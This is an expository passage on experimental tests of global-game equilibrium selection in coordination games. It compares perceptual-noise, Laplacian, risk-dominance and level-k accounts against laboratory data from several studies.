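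Woodford illustrates the difference with firms that want their price to match both the level of spending in the economy and the average price of other firms. If firms make errors only when choosing, prices vary from firm to firm, but the average price still moves one for one with spending. If firms instead perceive spending imprecisely, their estimates might move by an average of only 0.8 when spending moves by 1. If matching the other firms matters four times as much as matching spending, the average price moves by only 0.8/(1 + 0.2 × 4), or about 0.44. Each firm responds cautiously, partly because it expects the others to do the same.

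Both explanations predict that investment falls gradually as θ rises, so this pattern does not distinguish between them. It is evidence against the equilibrium in which players who know θ randomise, because in that equilibrium the probability of investing is (θ − 47)/16, which rises with θ. A smooth average can also come from people who each use a different sharp cutoff, so it does not show that individuals are imprecise.

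Subjects' behaviour at the same θ depended on which other values they had seen, which distinguishes perceptual errors from choice errors. In both quantal response equilibrium and level-k reasoning, players see the current θ exactly, so the distribution of other values is irrelevant. Frydman and Nunnari fitted these two models and a cognitive noise model, each with one free parameter. Cognitive noise fitted best, followed by level-k reasoning and then quantal response equilibrium. The other two models would fit better if their error rates could differ between the conditions, but neither model includes a reason for them to differ.

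### Which kinds of imprecision leave one equilibrium?

Global games usually assume that everyone sees the state with an error of a fixed form. But people can also choose what to focus on, and this choice can bring back several equilibria. In 2015 Ming Yang studied players who could buy any kind of information about the state. Its cost depended on how much it reduced their uncertainty, measured by entropy, not on how close together the states were. Telling 0.699 from 0.701 could therefore cost no more than telling 0.2 from 0.9.

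Suppose that everyone else in the investment game from the first section invests exactly when θ is above 0.7. A player needs to know only whether θ is above or below 0.7. Just above it, investing with the others earns about 0.7, and just below it, investing alone loses about 0.3. If telling the two cases apart takes little effort, the player does so and uses the same cutoff, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to use 0.7. The same reasoning works for other cutoffs between 0 and 1.

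Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, showed that the game again has a single equilibrium if no player can perfectly distinguish arbitrarily close states. Their condition, "infeasible perfect discrimination", rules out any strategy in which the probability of investing jumps at some state. The result also requires that paying attention to slightly different states takes about the same effort. As the effort needed to acquire information shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the threshold chosen by a player with Laplacian beliefs, which is ½ in the investment game.

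To see why a jump matters, suppose that people try to use the cutoff 0.7, but their probability of investing rises smoothly from 0 at θ = 0.69 to 1 at θ = 0.71. One player considers shifting their own strategy slightly to the left, so that they invest at slightly lower states. This changes their action only inside the narrow band, where the share of others who invest takes every value from 0 to 1 and averages ½. The additional investments therefore earn about

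0.7 − ½ = 0.2

on average, so the shift pays. The same is true at any cutoff above ½, and below ½ it pays to shift the other way. Better information makes the band narrower but doesn't change the average of ½ inside it. Only a complete jump removes the states at which some of the others invest and some don't.

Morris and Yang show that imprecise perception can select a single equilibrium even when players are able to distinguish sharply between nearby states, as long as doing so takes so much more effort than a close approximation that no player chooses to do it. If sharp distinctions take little effort, almost any cutoff between the dominance regions can be an equilibrium. The usual models of choice errors belong to this second group, because a player can control their errors at one state independently of nearby states.

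Experiments on perception generally support the condition when states have a natural order. Morris and Yang cite a study by Ambuj Dewan and Nathaniel Neligh, whose subjects found it harder to tell mixtures of red and blue balls apart when the proportions were closer. In a study by Mark Dean and Neligh, subjects had to identify the most common letter on a screen. Letters have no natural distance between them, and the experiment produced less evidence that some pairs were harder to distinguish than others.

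Aridor, Azeredo da Silveira and Woodford (2024) compared these theories in *Information-Constrained Coordination of Economic Behavior*, using an earlier version of Frydman and Nunnari's data. Yang's model predicts that investment jumps suddenly, and that investment at a given θ doesn't depend on how widely θ varies. In the data, investment changes gradually and does depend on the distribution of θ. Aridor and his coauthors explain both findings with a machine-learning model that sorts payoffs into a few internal categories. Training balances the payoff from the resulting choices against how well the categories describe the payoffs the player has encountered. The model can make arbitrarily sharp distinctions, but the ones it learns are often imprecise. The experiment is therefore evidence that people don't distinguish nearby payoffs sharply, but it doesn't show that they are unable to.

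### A dot instead of a number

Goryunov and Rigos (2020), in *Discontinuous and Continuous Stochastic Choice and Coordination in the Lab*, directly tested the role of sharp distinctions. Subjects played an investment game in pairs, with the state shown as the horizontal position of a dot on a screen. Investing was the better choice when the dot was far enough to the left. Before the dot appeared, each subject placed a vertical line to mark a cutoff.

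In one treatment, the line stayed on the screen when the dot appeared, so subjects could easily see which side the dot was on. In the other, the line disappeared, and subjects had to judge the dot's position without it. Both treatments used the same payoffs and the same dot. As intended, the probability of investing changed abruptly at the cutoff when the line was visible and gradually when it was not.

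Without the line, average behaviour matched the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Morris and Yang's theory predicts. With the line, it was closer to the efficient equilibrium. The theory allows several equilibria in that case, but Goryunov and Rigos found no support for subjects playing different ones. Frydman and Nunnari, in a 2023 version of their paper, describe behaviour in the two treatments as quite similar. They suggest that people who can see exactly which side the dot is on may still make errors in working out what each action is worth. Such errors could explain why several equilibria did not appear, but not why the visible line moved people towards the efficient one.

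### Thresholds and efficient play

Imprecise perception can explain why people use thresholds when the experimenter announces the state, but it explains less well where those thresholds lie. In Szkup and Trevino's game, most subjects who knew the state used the efficient threshold of 18, while small perceptual errors would lead to a threshold near 36. Frydman and Nunnari call these results largely consistent with their theory because subjects shared a single threshold, even though small errors would select a different one.

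Larger errors do not solve the problem. An error with a standard deviation of 20 would lower the predicted cutoff to 18.7, but people with errors that large would take the risk about 17 percent of the time even at θ = 0, where it cannot pay. Subjects who knew the state applied their cutoffs much more consistently than this.

Frydman and Nunnari's own data support the same conclusion. At θ = 55, about 62 percent of subjects in the wide condition invested when playing with a human partner, compared with 49 percent of those playing with the computer. Both groups saw the same numbers, so misperception cannot explain the extra investment. Something about playing with another person made people more willing to try for the efficient outcome.

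The experiment with the dot suggests that more precise perception may itself encourage efficient play. In Morris and Yang's theory, when people can sharply distinguish nearby states, the efficient equilibrium returns along with many others, but the theory doesn't explain why people would choose it. Applying the theory to an announced number also means assuming that people can sharply distinguish nearby numbers, which the cognitive-noise account denies.

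People might compare θ exactly with a number they can remember, such as the cost of 18, and use a rough sense of magnitude only when no such number is available, which would reconcile the results. But Frydman and Nunnari's subjects could have compared θ with the 63 shown on their screens, and most did not use it as a cutoff. They also changed partners every round and never saw results, unlike Szkup and Trevino's subjects. These differences may explain more of the gap in efficiency than perception does.

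## Which selection rule best predicts what people choose?

People behave much the same whether an experimenter announces the payoffs or sends private signals. We can therefore treat the global-game selection simply as a forecast, without settling where the noise comes from. We can then compare it with four rules that involve no private information: payoff dominance, risk dominance, the safest choice (the one with the best worst outcome), and the Laplacian rule (the best reply to Laplacian beliefs).

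Suppose ten people each choose between a safe €5 and a risky action, which pays €15 if at least seven of them choose it and nothing otherwise. Payoff dominance predicts that they take the risk, while the safest choice is the €5. A player with Laplacian beliefs thinks the number of others taking the risk is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. The risky action pays if six or more others choose it, which is four of the ten cases, so it is worth €6 on average and the player takes it. If the safe amount is €12 and all ten people are needed, the risky action is worth €1.50 on average and the player takes the €12.

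### A price for relying on others

These two cases come from Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, a working paper published in a journal in 2009. They wanted to measure how much money people would accept instead of depending on others. Psychologists and economists measure attitudes to risk similarly, by finding a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values as much as the lottery.

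The main experiment had 174 subjects in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 4, 7 or 10. Each subject made 40 choices between a safe action, A, and a risky one, B. The choices came in four lists of ten, and within each list A's payoff rose from €1.50 to €15 in steps of €1.50. In one list, B was a lottery that paid €15 with probability ⅔. In the other three, B paid €15 if at least one third, two thirds or all of the other group members also chose it, depending on the list.

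Subjects learned nothing about the others' choices until they had finished. The computer then picked one of the 40 situations at random and paid subjects only for that one, so nobody could offset a loss in one situation with a gain in another. Heinemann and his coauthors gave no feedback between situations because they wanted to explain groups' initial choices, and earlier experiments had shown that these often determine what a group eventually settles on.

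Under the Laplacian rule, B succeeds with probability 1 − (K − 1)/N in a group of N. The table shows the safe amount at which a risk-neutral player should switch from B to A. The global-game selection and the Laplacian rule are the same in these games. Risk dominance uses the calculation described earlier for the stag hunt with many hunters.

| Members who must choose B | Global-game selection and Laplacian rule | Risk dominance |
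|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | €11.25 | €10.23 |
| 3 of 7 | €10.71 | €9.91 |
| 4 of 10 | €10.50 | €9.81 |
| 3 of 4 | €7.50 | €7.50 |
| 5 of 7 | €6.43 | €6.71 |
| 7 of 10 | €6.00 | €6.36 |
| 4 of 4 | €3.75 | €4.77 |
| 7 of 7 | €2.14 | €3.33 |
| 10 of 10 | €1.50 | €2.64 |

These predictions depend much more on the share of people who must coordinate than on the size of the group. Group size has a large proportional effect only when everyone must coordinate.

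As predicted, subjects gave up B at a lower safe amount when it needed a larger share of the others. Most subjects' certainty equivalent for the lottery lay between their switching points for the games that needed one third and two thirds of the others. The global-game selection predicts the same order, since the lottery is worth €10 on average. Payoff dominance and the safest choice can't explain this pattern, because payoff dominance predicts B at every safe amount below €15 and the safest choice is always A.

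The experiment can hardly separate the global-game selection from risk dominance, because the two rules predict different choices in only 4 of the 90 coordination games, not counting the four in which the global-game rule makes a player indifferent. It cannot separate the global-game selection from the Laplacian rule. Success in these games is therefore evidence for a family of rules that balance the safe payoff against the number of people needed. An experiment by Schmidt and others, described by Heinemann and his coauthors, supports the same family. Behaviour in that experiment responded to how strongly one equilibrium risk-dominated the other, but not to how much more the efficient equilibrium paid.

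Individual choices varied widely, but group results were often easy to predict. For example, if each member of a group of seven chooses B with probability 0.8 and B needs three people, it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. In half of the games, Heinemann and colleagues could predict whether B would succeed with an error rate below 5 percent. This held in Frankfurt, in Barcelona and among 86 people at a meeting in Cologne, most of them members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Participants in the three cities differed significantly in how readily they chose B, perhaps because people expect more success when the others are like themselves.

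### What the subjects seemed to believe

A subject may have a low switching point because they doubt the other players or because they dislike risk. The lottery helps to separate the two. Suppose a subject switches to the sure payment at €7.50 in a lottery worth €10 on average, and at €4.50 in a coordination game. If they were indifferent to risk, the choice in the game would imply that they gave B a 30 percent chance of success. But the lottery choice shows that they dislike risk. If their satisfaction from money rises with a fixed power of the amount, the lottery choice implies a power of about 0.58, and the choice in the game then implies a belief of about 49 percent.

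Heinemann and his coauthors found that most subjects underestimated B's chances of success when it needed a third of the other players to choose it, and overestimated its chances when it needed two thirds or all of the others. Subjects' estimates changed less from game to game than the actual chances did.

The choices were consistent with subjects holding a belief about whether B would succeed, but not with their assigning a probability to each of the others choosing it. The second approach produces much more extreme forecasts. In a group of ten, someone who expects each of the others to choose B half the time should give B a 91 percent chance of success if it needs four people, 25 percent if it needs seven and 0.2 percent if it needs all ten. Under Laplacian beliefs, the chances are 70, 40 and 10 percent.

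Personal characteristics also mattered. People who avoided risk in the lottery, or who scored low on a questionnaire measure of seeking new experiences, gave up B at lower safe amounts. Older participants tended to keep choosing B at higher safe amounts. Including such characteristics significantly improved the statistical predictions, but a rule that prescribes the same choice for everyone cannot account for them.

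However, the switching points are not quite certainty equivalents. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, including Heinemann, point out in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (2022) that the safe amount was part of the game. Raising it from €6 to €9 makes B less attractive both because A pays more and because the other members have more reason to choose A. The method gives a precise value only for the game in which a subject is indifferent, and upper or lower bounds for the rest.

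In their own experiment, Bruttel and her coauthors asked subjects what sure amount they would accept instead of playing, without changing the game's payoffs. Most subjects were pessimistic about reaching the good outcome in a stag hunt. The median subject neither liked nor disliked depending on another person in itself. Caution in coordination games therefore seems to come mainly from low expectations of others, which could change with experience.

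### The selection as advice

The global-game selection worked well as advice to a single player. For most subjects in the 2009 study, it was close to the best reply to what the others had done. Heinemann and his coauthors also used each subject's lottery choices to estimate their satisfaction from different strategies. For most subjects, the global-game rule, calculated as if players were indifferent to risk, did better than every other strategy considered. The researchers recommend it for games played once with a prize of about €15, but warn that larger prizes could make people more risk-averse and another strategy better.

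Heinemann (2015) notes in *Deriving the Global-Game Selection in Games with many Actions and Asymmetric Players* that the rule may select the inefficient equilibrium. So even if following it is good advice for one depositor, someone trying to prevent a bank run shouldn't recommend it to all of them.

The exact rule also can't describe play in these games, because it predicts that everyone switches at the same point. To describe the spread of choices, the 2009 study used global games in which the noise doesn't vanish, and chose the amount of noise that best fitted the data. The fitted model matched the observed shares of B choices surprisingly well, and it also worked on games not used for the estimates. But the subjects all knew the payoffs, and Heinemann describes the noise as a tool that lets the model's players choose differently. The good fit shows that the model has roughly the right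 shape, but it is not evidence that subjects worked out an equilibrium with private signals. People who compare the safe amount with a rough chance of success, and sometimes misjudge that chance, would produce a similar curve.

### Players with unequal payoffs

An experiment can distinguish the global-game selection from the Laplacian rule only if its players have different payoffs. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) uses games based on products such as messaging services, which are worth more to each user when more people adopt them. Twelve players choose between a safe 34 points and entering a market, where each entrant earns more points as the number of entrants rises. Players A to C need few other entrants for entry to beat the safe option, while J to L need many.

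*Deriving the Global Game Selection in Games with many Actions* (Heinemann 2015), a talk about the experiment, gives payoffs and results from four sessions with 48 subjects. Subjects played 20 games without feedback, with a new random role in each. The table shows the payoff from entering in one of the games.

| Players | 1 entrant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
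| A–C | **30** | **33** | **36** | 39 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| D–F | 21 | 24 | 27 | **30** | **33** | **36** | 39 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 51 | 54 |
| G–I | 9 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 | **30** | **33** | **36** | 39 | 42 | 45 |
| J–L | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 | **30** | **33** | **36** |

"Nobody enters" is an equilibrium, since a lone entrant earns at most 30. "Everyone enters" is another, because even players J to L then earn 36.

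The global-game selection follows from splitting the game into four smaller ones, as in the earlier example of the firm and its lenders. In each smaller game, only one type of player decides, while the types that need fewer entrants have already entered and the others stay out. Only the payoffs in bold matter. If players D to F think that zero, one or two others of their own type are equally likely to enter, their expected payoff from entering is (30 + 33 + 36)/3 = 33 points, which is less than 34. The calculation is the same for every type, so the global game selects "nobody enters".

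A player who uses the Laplacian rule averages the whole row. The averages are 46.5 for players A to C, 37.5 for D to F, 27.75 for G to I and 18 for J to L, so the rule predicts that A to F enter and G to L stay out. Each group of three made 12 choices across the four sessions. Players A to C entered 11 times, D to F seven times, G to I twice and J to L once.

The global-game rule would also have been poor advice here. Given how often each type entered, a player in roles A to C could expect 43 points from entering, and a player in roles D to F could expect 35. Both groups should have entered, as the Laplacian rule recommends. The global-game selection was good advice in the 2009 games, but there it was identical to the Laplacian rule, so its success may have been due to that rule.

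The two rules also differ in how they respond to changes in the payoffs. In another game, the bold payoffs were the same but many of the others were lower, and entries fell from 21 of 48 to 10. The global-game selection is "nobody enters" in both games. When Heinemann instead added 3 points to each of the table's payoffs for entering, the bold payoffs averaged 36 and the selection changed to "everyone enters". Entries rose only from 21 to 29, and players J to L still entered just once.

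The following table compares the predictions of five rules with all 384 choices in the talk's first eight games. A level-1 player here expects each other player to enter with probability ½.

| Rule | Choices predicted correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian rule | 319 | 83% |
| Level-1 reasoning | 319 | 83% |
| Global-game selection | 235 | 61% |
| Safest choice (always stay out) | 215 | 56% |
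| Efficient equilibrium (always enter) | 169 | 44% |

These games can't separate the Laplacian rule from level-1 reasoning, but in the published study Heinemann found that the Laplacian rule predicted best overall. When he compared models that allow for random mistakes, the Laplacian rule and a level-k model both fitted better than a global game with an estimated amount of noise.

The Laplacian rule probably did better because it uses what a newcomer would notice. Someone in role A sees that entering risks at most 4 points and could gain 29, while someone in role J sees the opposite. The global-game selection ignores this difference. Its derivation requires players D to F to be confident that A to C will enter and that everyone in a harder role will stay out. Subjects who had never seen the others play had little reason to be that confident.

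A selection rule's success also depends on which rules it is compared with. Elbittar, Harrison and Muñoz (2014), in *Network Structure in a Link Formation Game*, had subjects form links with each other and found that the global-game approach predicted better than several criteria based on cooperation between players. Those criteria differ in kind from a simple average across a row of payoffs.

### Games with experience and a chance to wait

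Heinemann suggested that the global-game selection might describe repeated games better than single ones, because groups often move towards the best reply to their first choices. Duffy and Ochs's experiment gives this idea little support. Groups of ten played the currency game at least 30 times with feedback, yet their average cutoffs of about 30 and 52 were closer to the efficient cutoffs of 20 and 50 than to the global-game selection.

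In the version with ten rounds, players who had entered (chosen the risky action) could not withdraw. In theory, this solves the coordination problem. In the last round, a player whose entry completes the required number will enter. In the round before, a player can enter knowing that this will bring in the last person needed, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If waiting even slightly reduces a player's payoff, the only equilibrium that survives this reasoning is for everyone to enter at once whenever the state is above the safe payoff.

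Subjects did not behave this way when the safe payoff was 20. The average cutoff was 28.5 when waiting was free and 25.8 when each round of delay cost half a point, and neither differed significantly from the cutoff in the one-round game. At states between 30 and 35, an average of only three of the ten players entered in the first round when waiting was free, and six did when it was costly. Many of the rest waited to see what others did. With a safe payoff of 50, the average cutoff was 50.4, almost exactly as predicted, but subjects had been nearly as efficient in the one-round game.

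The cutoff from one version could therefore be used to predict the other well, although the two versions have different theoretical solutions. Duffy and Ochs conclude that economists may not lose much by modelling gradual events such as currency attacks as a single simultaneous choice. They caution that other payoffs might produce a larger difference between the two versions.

A wrong rule can also easily look accurate in their data. The state was equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 90. If every subject used a cutoff of 30, a forecast based on a cutoff of 42 would still be right 85 percent of the time, because the two cutoffs imply different choices only for states between 30 and 42. Similarly, subjects earned on average 96 percent of what they would have earned by following the theoretical cutoffs, even though most groups didn't follow them.

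The same problem affects the evidence that people apply a fixed cutoff. With a safe payoff of 20, the cutoffs subjects named in one half of a session matched their choices in the other half 87 percent of the time. For states between 30 and 35, where the choice was hardest, they matched only 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

### Not knowing how many others are playing

Players may also be unsure how many others are playing, as is common in large markets. In Ioannou and Makris (2019), *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, the number of players followed a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent events when only the average is known. The experiment ran online so that subjects couldn't count the people in the room, and a roulette wheel with unequal sections showed them the probabilities.

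Subjects could pay a non-refundable fee to register for a cash reward, which they received only if enough people registered. In one condition, they knew both the size of the reward and the number of players. In another, they knew the number of players but had only private hints about the size of the reward, as in a global game. In the third, they knew the size of the reward but not the number of players.

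Uncertainty about the number of players can rule out registering. Suppose the fee is €6, the cash amount is €10, and there is a 50 percent chance that enough people are playing. Even if everyone registers, each gets back only €5 on average, which is less than the fee, so nobody should register. If the chance is above 60 percent, several equilibria remain.

Ioannou and Makris compared uncertainty about the number of players with uncertainty about payoffs, in conditions where each should leave a single equilibrium. When the number of players was uncertain, the vast majority of subjects did not register, as predicted. When subjects had private signals about the payoff amount, they split almost evenly between registering and not registering, much as they did when they knew everything. Uncertainty about the number of players thus changed behaviour more and brought it closer to the theory.

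However, the two predictions require very different amounts of reasoning. A subject who doesn't know how many people are playing only has to see that registering loses money even in the best case, while a subject with a private hint has to think about how others will act on their hints and what those others expect in turn. Ioannou and Makris discuss limited depth of reasoning as a possible explanation for the difference.
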